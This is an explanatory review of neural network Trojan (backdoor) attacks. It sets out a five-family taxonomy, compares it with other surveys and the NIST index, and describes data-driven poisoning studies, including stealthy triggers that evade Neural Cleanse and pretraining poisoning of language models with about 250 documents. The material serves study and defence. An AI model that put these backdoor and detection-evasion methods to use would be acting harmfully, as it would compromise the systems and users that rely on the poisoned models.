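# Taxonomy of neural network Trojan attacks: data-driven, model-based, library-based, neuron-level and hardware-based approaches

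## What a neural network Trojan is

A neural network Trojan is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model, or in the system that runs it, that stays inactive until a particular condition appears in the input. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, gives the example of a face-recognition model that identifies a face as Bill Gates whenever a specific symbol appears in the picture. On other pictures the model works as its owner expects. The condition that activates the Trojan is the trigger (here, the symbol), and what the Trojan then does is its payload (here, the false identification). Many researchers use "backdoor" instead of "Trojan", usually with the same meaning.

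Trojans are a concern because few organisations now collect all their own data, train their own models and write their own software. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence community research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet everything it takes from outside. They also report that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild, and their scans of models in public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Most of what follows therefore rests on Trojans that researchers planted themselves.

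### Weights, layers and training

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. In an image classifier, the first layer holds the pixel values and the last has one neuron for each possible label. The classifier outputs the label whose neuron has the highest activation. Even a small network for reading handwritten digits, with 784 input pixels, 300 neurons in the middle layer and 10 output labels, has about 238,000 weights, and nobody can tell how the network will behave by looking at them.

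To set a network's weights, a training program runs labelled examples through the network, measures the gap between its outputs and the correct labels with a formula called the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The update rule is w ← w − α∇E, where E is the loss, ∇E is its slope with respect to the weights w, and α is the step size. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter, round of training that adapts a trained model to a particular task.

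Training applies the same update rule to every example, whoever supplied it. If a low loss requires the network to associate a yellow sticker with a certain label, training will tend towards weights that do so. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) attributes this vulnerability to spare capacity. It cites the universal approximation theorem, which states that a network with enough hidden neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, including one with a small exception built into it. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, so experiments were needed to show that an attacker can find them.

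### The formal definition

Let f be a clean model and g the Trojaned version of it. Let x be an ordinary input with correct label y, x* the same input with the trigger, and y* the label the attacker wants. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, express the classic image Trojan with two conditions:

- without the trigger, f(x) = g(x) = y
- with the trigger, f(x*) = y but g(x*) = y*

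They treat g as one model that performs two tasks, its normal one and the attacker's, and switches to the attacker's when the trigger appears. Both tasks share the same outputs, so y* has to be a label the model could already give. The payload can be more complex than one fixed label. In one of their demonstrations, a model that counts the faces in a photograph secretly recognises particular people.

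For images the simplest trigger is a small patch, which a mask m and a pattern d describe:

x* = (1 − m)x + m·d

The multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. Take a grey image of three by three pixels, with 0 for black and 255 for white, and a patch that covers two pixels in the bottom row:

| Row | Image x | Mask m | Pattern d | Triggered image x* |
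|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 120, 130, 125 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 120, 130, 125 |
| Middle | 118, 122, 127 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 118, 122, 127 |
| Bottom | 119, 121, 124 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 255 | 119, 0, 255 |

For example, the last pixel is (1 − 1)·124 + 1·255 = 255. A mask value between 0 and 1 blends the two images. At 0.2, the same pixel becomes 0.8·124 + 0.2·255, or about 150, which is much harder to notice.

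Defenders can also use the formula to detect Trojans. In trigger inversion, the defender starts with a suspect model and a candidate label and searches for the m and d that make the model assign that label to inputs. *Neural Cleanse* made this method well known, and *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (2022) reuses it.

Many triggers do not fit the formula. A trigger can be a real object in front of the camera, such as a pair of sunglasses, or a style of writing. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also built "semantic" Trojans, where the trigger already occurs in some ordinary inputs and the attacker never modifies the input. One made a model classify every review containing a certain name as positive.

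### Why an accuracy test misses it

Clean accuracy and attack success rate measure how well a Trojan works. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that activate the payload.

Suppose a city tests a road-sign classifier on 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show an 80 km/h sign, and the payload is the label "80 km/h". A clean model labels 970 photographs correctly and the Trojaned one 968, for clean accuracies of 97.0% and 96.8%. The standard error of each figure is about half a percentage point, so the difference is too small to distinguish from noise. Someone who knows the trigger then pastes it onto the 900 photographs that show other signs. The 80 km/h signs are excluded because the payload is already their correct label. The Trojaned model labels 882 of the 900 photographs "80 km/h",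 an attack success rate of 98%. The clean model gives that label to 9 of them, or 1%, by ordinary error.

The city sees only the first pair of numbers. Even if its test set happened to include one triggered photograph, measured accuracy would fall by only a tenth of a point. A defender also cannot count on the trigger appearing by chance. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) designed a text trigger that never occurs in Wikipedia.

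Real measurements are similar to the invented ones. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) trained digit-reading networks on 60,000 handwritten digits plus 864 images of a "4" printed in computer fonts, which served as the trigger. They made ten Trojaned networks, each with a different digit as the attacker's label. On average, the payload occurred on 99.2% of the printed fours in the test set. Clean accuracy averaged 97.77%, compared with 97.97% for a network without a Trojan, a difference of 20 mistakes per 10,000 digits. One of the ten networks had "4" as its target, which is the correct reading of a printed four, but leaving it out would barely change the average.

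### Poisoning, adversarial examples and malware

Other kinds of attack can resemble Trojans. Poisoning means interfering with a model during training. Some Trojans are planted this way, but much poisoning aims only to make the model worse at everything. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an early case in which researchers fed a spam filter "spam" full of words from legitimate email, so that it began to block legitimate messages. Standard performance metrics usually reveal this kind of damage. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs. Like a Trojan, it can leave overall accuracy intact, but it gives the attacker no trigger to apply to new inputs.

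An adversarial example is an input altered to exploit an unmodified model's existing weaknesses and make it give a wrong answer. Some adversarial patches work on almost any image, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov concede that patch Trojans achieve the same effect but require the attacker to change the model as well as the input. One reason to use a Trojan anyway is reliability. Clifford and colleagues point out that adversarial attacks aren't guaranteed to succeed, particularly when the model is already in service and queries to it are limited. An attacker who plants a Trojan can choose a convenient trigger and test it in advance.

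If a small patch makes a model fail, the cause may be a Trojan, an adversarial pattern or bad training, and these can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Reese and colleagues name this confusion as a major source of false alarms in their programme. They trained their test models to be accurate and to resist adversarial examples so that the planted Trojans would stand out, but the false alarms continued. They also found "natural Trojans", accidental shortcuts such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds, which an attacker could exploit even though nobody planted them. The formal definition describes a model's behaviour and doesn't show whether anyone intended it.

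Malware in a model file is different from a neural network Trojan. Some file formats for saved models can run code when opened. Python's "pickle" format is the best-known case, and *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading such files safely, cites several reports of malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Reese and colleagues note that the malicious models found in repositories did not rely on hidden triggers. They target the computer, and the model's predictions may be sound. The distinction is less clear for attacks on the software around a model. The NIST taxonomy leaves attacks on the platform to ordinary cybersecurity, whereas Jin and colleagues count a Trojan in a software library as a neural network Trojan. A workable test for a neural network Trojan is whether something in the model's input sets off the payload.

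### Where the idea came from

The name comes from ordinary software, where a Trojan is a harmful program inside a useful one. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, can add a backdoor to the software it compiles even when the source code is clean. Chip designers also worried about hardware Trojans, malicious circuits that make a chip misbehave under rare conditions.

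*Neural Trojans* applied the idea of a hardware Trojan to neural networks. In its example, a company buys a trained face-recognition network to control its doors, but the vendor has also trained the network to accept a spy's face. Liu and colleagues noted that, like a product with a hardware Trojan, the network works on the vast majority of inputs, and the Trojan activates only under rare conditions. They also noted two differences that favour the attacker. People expect a network to make occasional mistakes, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that it contains a Trojan. The buyer also has no trusted copy for comparison, which hardware testers call a "golden chip".

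Gu and colleagues described a similar attack, BadNets, in the same year. *Neural Trojans* considered only Trojans in the weights, but noted that an attacker could also use the network's structure or extra circuitry. Jin and colleagues later extended the software analogy to every component and sorted the attacks into five families: data-driven, model-based, library-based, neuron-level and hardware-based.

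### From data to chip

An attacker's knowledge is separate from what the attacker can change. White-box access means knowing the model's architecture and weights, gray-box access means having partial knowledge, and black-box access means working without that knowledge, perhaps only by sending inputs and reading the outputs. These terms are not used consistently. Vassilev and colleagues include the training data in white-box knowledge, and Reese and colleagues at one point use "white-box" for an attacker who can alter that data. Comparing threats described only as "white-box" therefore requires checking what the term means in each case.

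What an attacker can change depends on the stage. The road-sign classifier starts as photographs, and anyone who publishes or labels pictures that a dataset collects can influence it. Large image datasets are often spread across many web domains, and Reese and colleagues recount a 2023 demonstration that an attacker could buy an expired domain and serve altered pictures from it. After collection, the developer's staff and scripts clean, split and order the data, and an attacker could interfere at each step.

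In training, engineers choose the architecture, the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate. A contractor who trains the model for the city controls all of this, and developers of the libraries involved control it to a lesser degree. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted Trojans by altering only the code that computes the loss, without seeing the training data or the finished model. Their attack is therefore black-box, but it gives the attacker a great deal of control. In the three popular code repositories they examined, the automated tests checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

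The finished weights are then distributed as a file. The uploader or anyone who breaks into the host can alter it, and an attacker can also publish a Trojaned model under a name that resembles a trusted one. The recipient may fine-tune the model before use, which sometimes weakens a Trojan. When Liu and colleagues continued training their networks on 12,000 clean digits, the attack success rate fell from 99.2% to 5.9%, and clean accuracy fell by about two points. That result concerns one small network with a Trojan in its weights.

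Before the classifier runs in a car, a deep-learning compiler turns it into a program optimised for particular hardware. The compiler translates the computational graph, meaning the network's operations and the connections between them, into machine code in steps. Anyone who writes the compiler, contributes a component to it or ships a ready-compiled model can add behaviour that was never in the data or the weights. As evidence that such access is realistic, Clifford and colleagues cite a malicious dependency that got into test builds of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, in December 2022. Developers often also round the weights to fewer bits at this point to save memory. One published Trojan stays dormant until they do, so a test of the full-precision model would miss it.

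Finally, when the program runs, an intruder with control of the operating system can overwrite weights in memory, or a physical fault can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1. A chip designer or manufacturer can also build a malicious circuit into the accelerator, the chip that does the network's arithmetic.

Clifford and colleagues identify 24 points along this path where a defender could look for a Trojan, from the raw data to the model's answers. They argue that some Trojans can be found reliably only at the stage where they were inserted. If the compiler added the Trojan, even a complete audit of the photographs and the weights will not reveal it, because neither contains it.

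## How to decide which family an attack belongs to

Jin and colleagues define each of the five families by what the attacker does, and for four of them they also state how much the attacker must know about the model:

- A data-driven Trojan comes from poisoned training data. The attacker treats the model as a black box.
- A model-based Trojan comes from manipulating a model with specially designed data, or from changing its structure. It ties the trigger closely to particular parts of the network and generally requires white-box access.
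- A library-based Trojan relies on a machine-learning framework or its programming interfaces. It activates when the network runs together with the malicious code. The definition gives no level of access.
- A neuron-level Trojan comes from directly manipulating the inside of the model, such as its weights or activation functions, with white-box access.
- A hardware-based Trojan uses hardware outside the model as the key that activates hidden behaviour. Planting it mostly requires white-box access, but the attacker can treat the model as a black box once it is in service.

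These definitions overlap. Adding a few neurons to a finished model changes its structure, which makes the Trojan model-based, but it also manipulates the model's internals, which makes the Trojan neuron-level. Both definitions assume white-box access, so the attacker's level of access doesn't distinguish them.

The families overlap because their names describe two different things. "Data-driven" and "library-based" describe the entry point, which is the component the attacker could change. "Neuron-level" describes where the malicious behaviour sits when the model runs, and "hardware-based" can describe either.

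### Entry point and location

Suppose the city's road-sign classifier reads any sign with a yellow sticker as "80 km/h", and an examiner traces the fault to the weights. At least four histories would fit:

- A photo supplier added mislabelled pictures of stickered signs to the training set.
- The contractor who trained the model added such pictures privately and delivered the result.
- A tampered library changed the loss during training.
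- An intruder edited the weights in the finished file.

Data-driven, model-based, library-based and neuron-level attacks can all place a Trojan in a network's weights. In principle, they could produce identical files, and then no scan of the weights could tell them apart. To identify the family, an examiner would need purchase records, training logs and file checksums. Without such evidence, the examiner can report only that the Trojan is in the weights and that its entry point is unknown.

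Attacks with the same entry point can also place the backdoor in different locations. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's malicious loss code is software, but it puts the backdoor in the weights. ImpNet, the compiler attack by Clifford and colleagues, also enters through software, but it changes the compiled program and leaves the weights clean.

It therefore helps to record both. The entry point tells a defender whose access to restrict, and the location tells them what to inspect.

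Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar separation in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. They record when the attacker acts (on the training data, on the model's parameters or at inference, when the model is in use) separately from how the model encodes the Trojan, for example in a few hijacked neurons or across many layers. Their scheme covers only encodings inside the model, so it has no place for a Trojan in a compiler or a circuit. It also lists some attacks twice. For example, they discuss an attack that generates a new trigger for each image both as dataset poisoning and as injection at inference. Any Trojan could be listed twice in this way, because the attacker plants it at one time and presents the trigger at another.

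### Six questions

Six questions, asked in order, are enough to name the family in most cases. The first "yes" from question 2 onwards decides it.

1. Does the system behave normally until a trigger appears? If it misbehaves from the start, or if the harm comes simply from opening a file, the attack is sabotage, ordinary poisoning or malware, and no family applies.
2. Did the attacker add or alter a circuit? The Trojan is hardware-based.
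3. Did the attacker alter software that trains, compiles or runs the model? It is library-based, even if the result ends up in the weights.
4. Did the attacker change the weights or structure directly, and not through training? It is neuron-level.
5. Did the attacker train or retrain a model, or part of one, and pass it on? It is model-based.
6. Did the attacker only supply or alter training examples? It is data-driven.

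The trigger in question 1 is usually in the model's input, but Jin and colleagues describe a hardware design whose trigger can be a voltage or a sensor reading.

The questions run roughly from the chip back to the data because attackers at a late stage often use methods from an earlier one. A malicious model supplier may poison its own training set, and malicious loss code creates triggered examples during training. If the question about data came first, most of these attacks would count as data-driven.

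An incident's family depends on what the attacker actually changed, while a published method's family depends on the least access needed to carry it out. BadNets, for example, adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels. This requires access only to the training data, so the method is data-driven. But if a company trains a model this way and sells it, the incident is model-based.

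The table gives the usual profile of each family.

| Family | Entry point | Location | Knowledge usually needed | Time of insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-driven | Training data | Weights | Black-box | Data collection or labelling |
| Model-based | Model file | Weights | White-box | Training or retraining, before the victim receives the model |
| Library-based | Software | Weights, computational graph or software | Black-box | Training, compilation or running |
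| Neuron-level | Model file or stored weights | Weights, computational graph or memory | White-box | Usually after training, sometimes while the model runs |
| Hardware-based | Hardware | Circuit, sometimes together with weights | White-box to plant, black-box in use | Chip design or manufacture |

The knowledge column follows Jin and colleagues except for the library-based row. That row follows *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020), which rates malicious training code as black-box.

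The attacker's knowledge is worth recording, but it should not be used to decide the family, because it is the least reliable column and has exceptions in at least three families. Gao and colleagues rate attacks through data collection as gray-box, because some ways of poisoning images without mislabelling them depend on how the victim's model represents images internally. Jin and colleagues call hardware-based Trojans mostly white-box, but include one in a memory controller that needs no information about the model's parameters. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes an attacker who inserts a malicious branch into a compiled model without any background information about the model.

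### Hard cases

Some attacks seem to fit two families until the questions are applied in order.

- Malicious loss code is library-based, because the attacker changed software. Its location is the weights, so an inspection of the software that later runs the model would find nothing.
- Bit flips aimed at chosen neurons are neuron-level. A physical fault changes the stored weights, but the chip itself is as its maker designed it, so question 2 does not apply.
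- A malicious branch in the architecture is neuron-level if someone edited the model's structure and library-based if a compiler added the branch. The location is the computational graph in both cases.
- A Trojan split between model and chip is hardware-based, because it cannot work without the altered circuit. A full record lists both entry points, since the attacker also has to get a specially trained network onto that chip.
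- In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only their updated copies. A participant who merely poisons local examples carries out a data-driven attack, while one who submits a deliberately manipulated copy carries out a model-based one.
- One attack hides malicious program code in the least significant bits of the weights, where it barely affects accuracy. It is neuron-level if an unmodified runtime system extracts and runs the code, and library-based if the attacker had to alter that system. Jin and colleagues describe it in the first way, whereas Wang, Hassan and Akhtar stress the attacker's access to software.

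### Misplacements in the 2024 survey

Jin and colleagues do not always follow their own definitions. They discuss BadNets and latent backdoors as data-driven, but their summary table lists both among its six model-based papers. A latent backdoor is an incomplete Trojan in a general-purpose model. It becomes active when someone adapts the model to a task that includes the attacker's chosen label. By the six questions, BadNets is data-driven, but latent backdoors are model-based because the attacker has to retrain a model and get other people to reuse it.

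Two more attacks appear to be in the wrong row. The table lists them as data-driven, but both reach the victim through a model. One plants a Trojan in a pre-trained model for graphs, which are data about linked items. The other plants a Trojan in a large "teacher" model so that it survives when a "student" model learns from the teacher's outputs. Gao and colleagues put the graph attack under pre-trained models.

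The survey also divides attacks that use physical faults between two families, listing a bit-flip attack called TBT as neuron-level and another fault-injection attack as hardware-based. One version of the second attack enlarges a bias, a constant added to a neuron's sum, to make the network more likely to output a particular label. The survey doesn't mention a trigger for this attack, and without one the attack would fail question 1. Elsewhere, Jin and colleagues describe the attacks in all four papers in their hardware row as neuron-based attacks that need hardware support.

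The library row has the weakest support. Only one of its two papers, the loss-code attack, clearly describes a Trojan. The other studies security bugs in machine-learning frameworks and the packages they depend on. Jin and colleagues list 15 of these bugs, which can crash a program, make it hang or overflow its memory. These bugs are dangerous, but they are ordinary programming errors, not hidden behaviour that someone planted. The row omits ImpNet, which had appeared in 2022 and is a much clearer example of the family.

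The five families are still usable despite these errors, but the survey's general remarks about a family may not hold for every paper in its row.

### Other ways to sort the same attacks

Other surveys divide the field differently, and each scheme suits a different job.

*A Survey on Neural Trojans* (Liu, Mondal and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three methods: poisoning the training data, modifying the training algorithm, and interfering with the network's execution at the binary level. This is a convenient first division for a team that controls its own training, because it separates checks on the dataset, the training code and the running system. It is less useful to someone who downloads a finished model, since someone else controlled both the data and the algorithm.

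Gao and colleagues sort attacks by the opportunity that the attacker exploits. Their six "attack surfaces" are:

- code poisoning, through the software used for training
- outsourcing, where a customer pays a service to train the model
- pretrained models, which the victim adapts to a new task
- data collection from sources the victim does not control
- collaborative learning, which includes federated learning
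- post-deployment, when the attacker tampers with a model already in service

An organisation can use this scheme to judge its exposure by going down the list and crossing out whatever it does not do. The scheme also separates two situations that the model-based family combines. A company hired to train a model sees the customer's data and knows the task. Someone who publishes a general-purpose model has to guess how others will use it, and Gao and colleagues report that attack success rates are usually lower as a result. The scheme's main gap is hardware, since none of the six surfaces covers a malicious circuit.

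Wang, Hassan and Akhtar first ask whether the attacker poisoned the training data. The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to inspect a dataset. But their "non-poisoning" group combines malicious loss code, weight edits, bit flips, inserted branches and an attack split between model and chip, which call for quite different defences. The boundary is also blurred, because malicious loss code creates poisoned examples. It does so only inside the training program, so inspecting the stored dataset would miss them.

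Reese and colleagues use three categories: data poisoning, weight poisoning and changes to the architecture. They have no category for libraries or hardware. The three categories fit the situation their programme studied, in which a buyer receives a finished model and must decide whether to trust it. Reese and colleagues concentrated on Trojans in the weights because they considered architectural changes easier to discover, since most models follow well-known published designs and a buyer can ask the seller to justify any deviation.

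The next table shows how differently the schemes classify the same attacks. The "five families" column lists where Jin and colleagues put each attack, including their inconsistent placements. The last column applies the definitions of Reese and colleagues, who do not classify every attack themselves.

| Attack | Five families | Six attack surfaces | Poisoned data or not | Data, weights or architecture |
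|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data-driven in the text, model-based in the table | Outsourcing and pretrained | Poisoning | Data |
| Malicious loss code | Library-based | Code poisoning | Non-poisoning | No clear match |
| Bit flips in chosen weights | Neuron-level | Post-deployment | Non-poisoning | Weights |
| Extra neurons or modules added to a model | Neuron-level, though the model-based definition also fits | Pretrained | Non-poisoning | Architecture |
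| Trojan split between model and chip | Hardware-based | No match | Non-poisoning | No clear match |

Only the five-family scheme has a specific category for the last attack, which is a good reason to keep it despite its loose definitions. For the first four attacks, the six surfaces are more informative about how the attacker got in.

### Counterparts in the NIST taxonomy

Organisations that report incidents may prefer the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues because it has standard identifiers for types of attack. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its index only partly covers the five families.

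| Family | Closest entry in the NIST index |
|---|---|
| Data-driven | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023); clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021) |
| Model-based | Model poisoning (NISTAML.026 or NISTAML.051) |
| Neuron-level | Model poisoning, with no separate entry for direct edits |
| Library-based | None |
| Hardware-based | None |

"Clean-label" means the poisoned examples keep labels that look correct. Model poisoning has several identifiers because the index arranges attacks by the kind of harm. NISTAML.026 covers violations of a model's integrity, such as making it give wrong answers, and NISTAML.051 covers attacks through the supply chain. NISTAML.011 covers model poisoning that makes a system unavailable or useless, so it does not suit a Trojan that leaves normal performance intact.

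The March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues is still current. In June 2025 NIST noted an error on the first page of the index, which it plans to correct in a future revision, so anyone citing an identifier should check the list of planned changes. The index has no specific identifier for a Trojan in a compiler or a chip, so an incident report will have to state the entry point and location in words.

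## Data-driven Trojans, planted through training examples

To plant a data-driven Trojan, an attacker only has to get some examples into the training data. The developer's normal training then creates the Trojan. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this data poisoning and uses "model poisoning" for attacks that change the training procedure.

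### How training links the trigger to the target

A photo supplier could plant a Trojan by giving the city training pictures of signs that have a yellow sticker and are wrongly labelled "80 km/h". The rest of the dataset is correct.

A simplified calculation shows what training does with these pictures. It covers only the output neuron for "80 km/h", which has two inputs. One is 1 if the picture shows a stop sign, the other is 1 if it shows the sticker, and otherwise they are 0. The neuron's output p is the probability that the label is "80 km/h". With the loss that most classifiers use, the slope for each weight is (p − y) times that weight's input, where y is 1 if the example's label is "80 km/h" and 0 otherwise.

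Suppose earlier training has brought the stop-sign weight to −4, while the sticker weight is still 0. For every stop sign, p is then about 0.018. The next batch contains 99 clean stop signs and one poisoned one:

| Examples | Slope for the stop-sign weight | Slope for the sticker weight |
|---|---|---|
| 99 clean stop signs | 99 × 0.018 = 1.78 | 0 |
| 1 poisoned stop sign | 0.018 − 1 = −0.98 | −0.98 |
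| Total | 0.80 | −0.98 |

The update rule subtracts the slope, so the stop-sign weight falls a little further and the sticker weight rises. The 99 clean pictures outweigh the poisoned one in the first column, but they contribute nothing to the second because their sticker input is 0. As training repeats this step, the sticker weight grows until it overrides the stop sign. Adding another 10,000 clean stop signs would not change the second column, which is one reason the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the dataset. In a real network, many features share the same weights, so clean examples interfere somewhat with the trigger.

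The attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights, because the developer's training program computes the gradients. This works with any architecture that can detect the sticker. The attacker must still know roughly what the model is for, which labels it uses and how to get examples into its training data.

Experiments on real networks support this account. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) added a small box to 200 traffic-sign images from a single class, 0.5% of the training set, and gave them a false label. The Trojan then worked on 99.6% of triggered images from that class and on 54.6% of triggered images across all classes. When they pasted the box onto random pictures that belonged to no class, the model gave 98.7% of them the attacker's label, so the box was enough without a sign behind it. Varying the poisoned examples also helped, because the more their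 backgrounds differ, the more consistently the trigger is the only thing they share. With 2,000 poisoned images from ten classes, the trigger worked on 95.8% of images across all classes, compared with 67.1% when all 2,000 came from one class.

In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) describe the same process geometrically. Poisoned examples form a dense patch in the space of possible inputs, and training shifts the model's decision boundary to accommodate them. This is easiest when the patch is very dense, when few ordinary examples lie nearby, or when the model's confidence in that region was already low.

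### The first demonstrations

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied some of the training images, added a trigger to the copies, changed their labels and trained on the originals and copies together. They began with a network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They ran 90 attacks, one for every ordered pair of different digits. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the payload failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

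They then poisoned a detector for US traffic signs, trained on a dataset of 8,612 images, so that it would classify a stop sign with a small picture stuck to it as a speed-limit sign. A yellow square worked on 90.3% of stop signs, a flower on 93.7% and a bomb on 94.2%. A real yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office also worked. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% without a Trojan and between 87.1% and 90.2% with one. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer who checked each class separately might have noticed.

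Gu and colleagues also found that some filters in the first layer of the digit reader responded specifically to the trigger. In the sign detector, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

BadNets introduced the poisoning method, but its attacker has more control than someone who only supplies images. The attacker trains the model for the victim, and in some of the digit experiments Gu and colleagues could get training to converge only by adjusting the step size or batch size, which a data supplier cannot change.

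Chen, Liu and colleagues showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) that an attacker does not need this control. Their attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can add only a few examples. They tested the attack on a face-recognition network with a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

In the simplest version, the attacker adds five slightly noisy copies of one photograph to the training data, labelled as someone else. In ten trials, the trained network gave the false identity to the photograph and to every new noisy copy of it. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, against 97.83% without poisoning. This Trojan responds only to that photograph and its near-copies. A more general version used a pair of glasses as the trigger, so that anyone wearing them would pass as the target person. With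 57 poisoned images, about 0.01% of the dataset, the attack succeeded around 90% of the time. Other glasses did not activate the Trojan.

The glasses in that test were added digitally. Results varied more when five volunteers wore real ones. The poisoned images used to test each volunteer now included real photographs of the other four. For two volunteers, 40 poisoned images were enough for sunglasses to work from all five camera angles, but for the other three, some angles still failed after 200.

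### Variants that hide the examples or narrow the trigger

Someone looking through the training images could notice a sticker or a pair of glasses that keeps appearing, so Chen and colleagues also tried faint triggers. They blended a pattern into the whole image by setting the mask in the earlier patch formula to the same strength, α, at every pixel. The attacker can use a low α in the training data, where people may look, and a higher one to activate the Trojan. With 115 poisoned images and a pattern of random noise at α = 0.2, the attack succeeded 1.8% of the time when the trigger was shown at α = 0.1, 53.7% at 0.2 and 97.4% at 0.5.

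Some triggers are much less effective when they are faint. With 57 poisoned images, faint purple sunglasses still gave a success rate above 90%, but large black-framed glasses gave 7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they change a larger area around the eyes.

Clean-label poisoning keeps the labels of poisoned examples correct, which avoids two problems for attackers. First, someone checking the data can notice a false label, such as the wrong name on a photograph of a person, even when the trigger is invisible. Second, some attackers cannot control the labels. Companies that build malware detectors, for example, often use files that the public submits to shared services, where existing antivirus programs label them.

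Severi and colleagues studied this case. Their attacker takes harmless programs, sets a few measurable features to chosen values and submits the files. Antivirus programs correctly label them harmless. The classifier learns to treat that combination of values as a sign of harmless software, and the attacker later gives the same values to malware.

The sticker calculation suggests why this is harder. A classifier can usually recognise a harmless program without the trigger. If it already gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the slope for the trigger weight is only 0.05 in size, about a twentieth of the slope from the mislabelled stop sign, so the attacker needs more examples or a better trigger. Severi and colleagues chose their triggers by estimating how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. They poisoned 1% of the training set, or 6,000 files. Against a neural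 network with 2,351 input features, a 32-feature trigger let through about 95% of previously detected malware, and a 128-feature trigger let through more than 99%.

Those figures are for an attacker who can set any feature, which real files do not allow. Severi and colleagues found only 17 features that a general tool could change in Windows programs. With triggers limited to these features, one of their attacks on the network let 59% of the malware through. After the changes, the malware kept its harmful function in only 61% to 66% of cases. The attacker doesn't need the victim's model, because a substitute trained on the same features can guide the choice of trigger. But the attacker does need to know which features the victim's model uses. Clean-label poisoning can therefore require more knowledge than the usual black-box description of data-driven attacks suggests.

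Faint and clean-label Trojans can still have a trigger that works on almost any input, which makes them easier to find by trigger inversion. Tang and colleagues designed a source-specific Trojan, which works only on inputs from a chosen class. In a face-recognition system, the trigger might cause one employee to be identified as the chief executive but have no effect when anyone else wears it.

To achieve this, the attacker adds two kinds of example, both with the trigger. Attack samples come from the chosen class and have a false label, while cover samples come from other classes and keep their correct labels. The cover samples push the sticker weight back down, so the network can now reach a low loss only by responding to the combination of trigger and class. With 2% attack samples and 0.1% cover samples, the Trojan worked on 97.0% of triggered images from the chosen class and on 12.1%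 of those from other classes. Raising the cover samples to 1% reduced the rate for other classes to 4.7% without weakening the attack.

Tang and colleagues then built 1,376 traffic-sign models with such Trojans and ran Neural Cleanse, the trigger-inversion method of Wang and colleagues, on all of them. It flagged the attacker's label in only 89 models, or 6.5%, and raised 3,096 false alarms about other labels. However, the attacker has to plant more examples and gets a less flexible Trojan.

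### How many documents a language model needs

Large language models first learn to predict text from the web and other sources, a stage called pretraining. Their training data consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and larger models usually train on more of them. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, larger models would therefore be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data, they used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents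 and ran each version with three random seeds.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's text with and without the trigger. They counted an average increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

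With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and by the end of training the increase was above 200. The poisoned share of the largest model's data was tiny:

- 250 documents × about 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 13 billion parameters × 20 tokens = 260 billion training tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model. The shares differed by a factor of more than 20, but the effect was similar.

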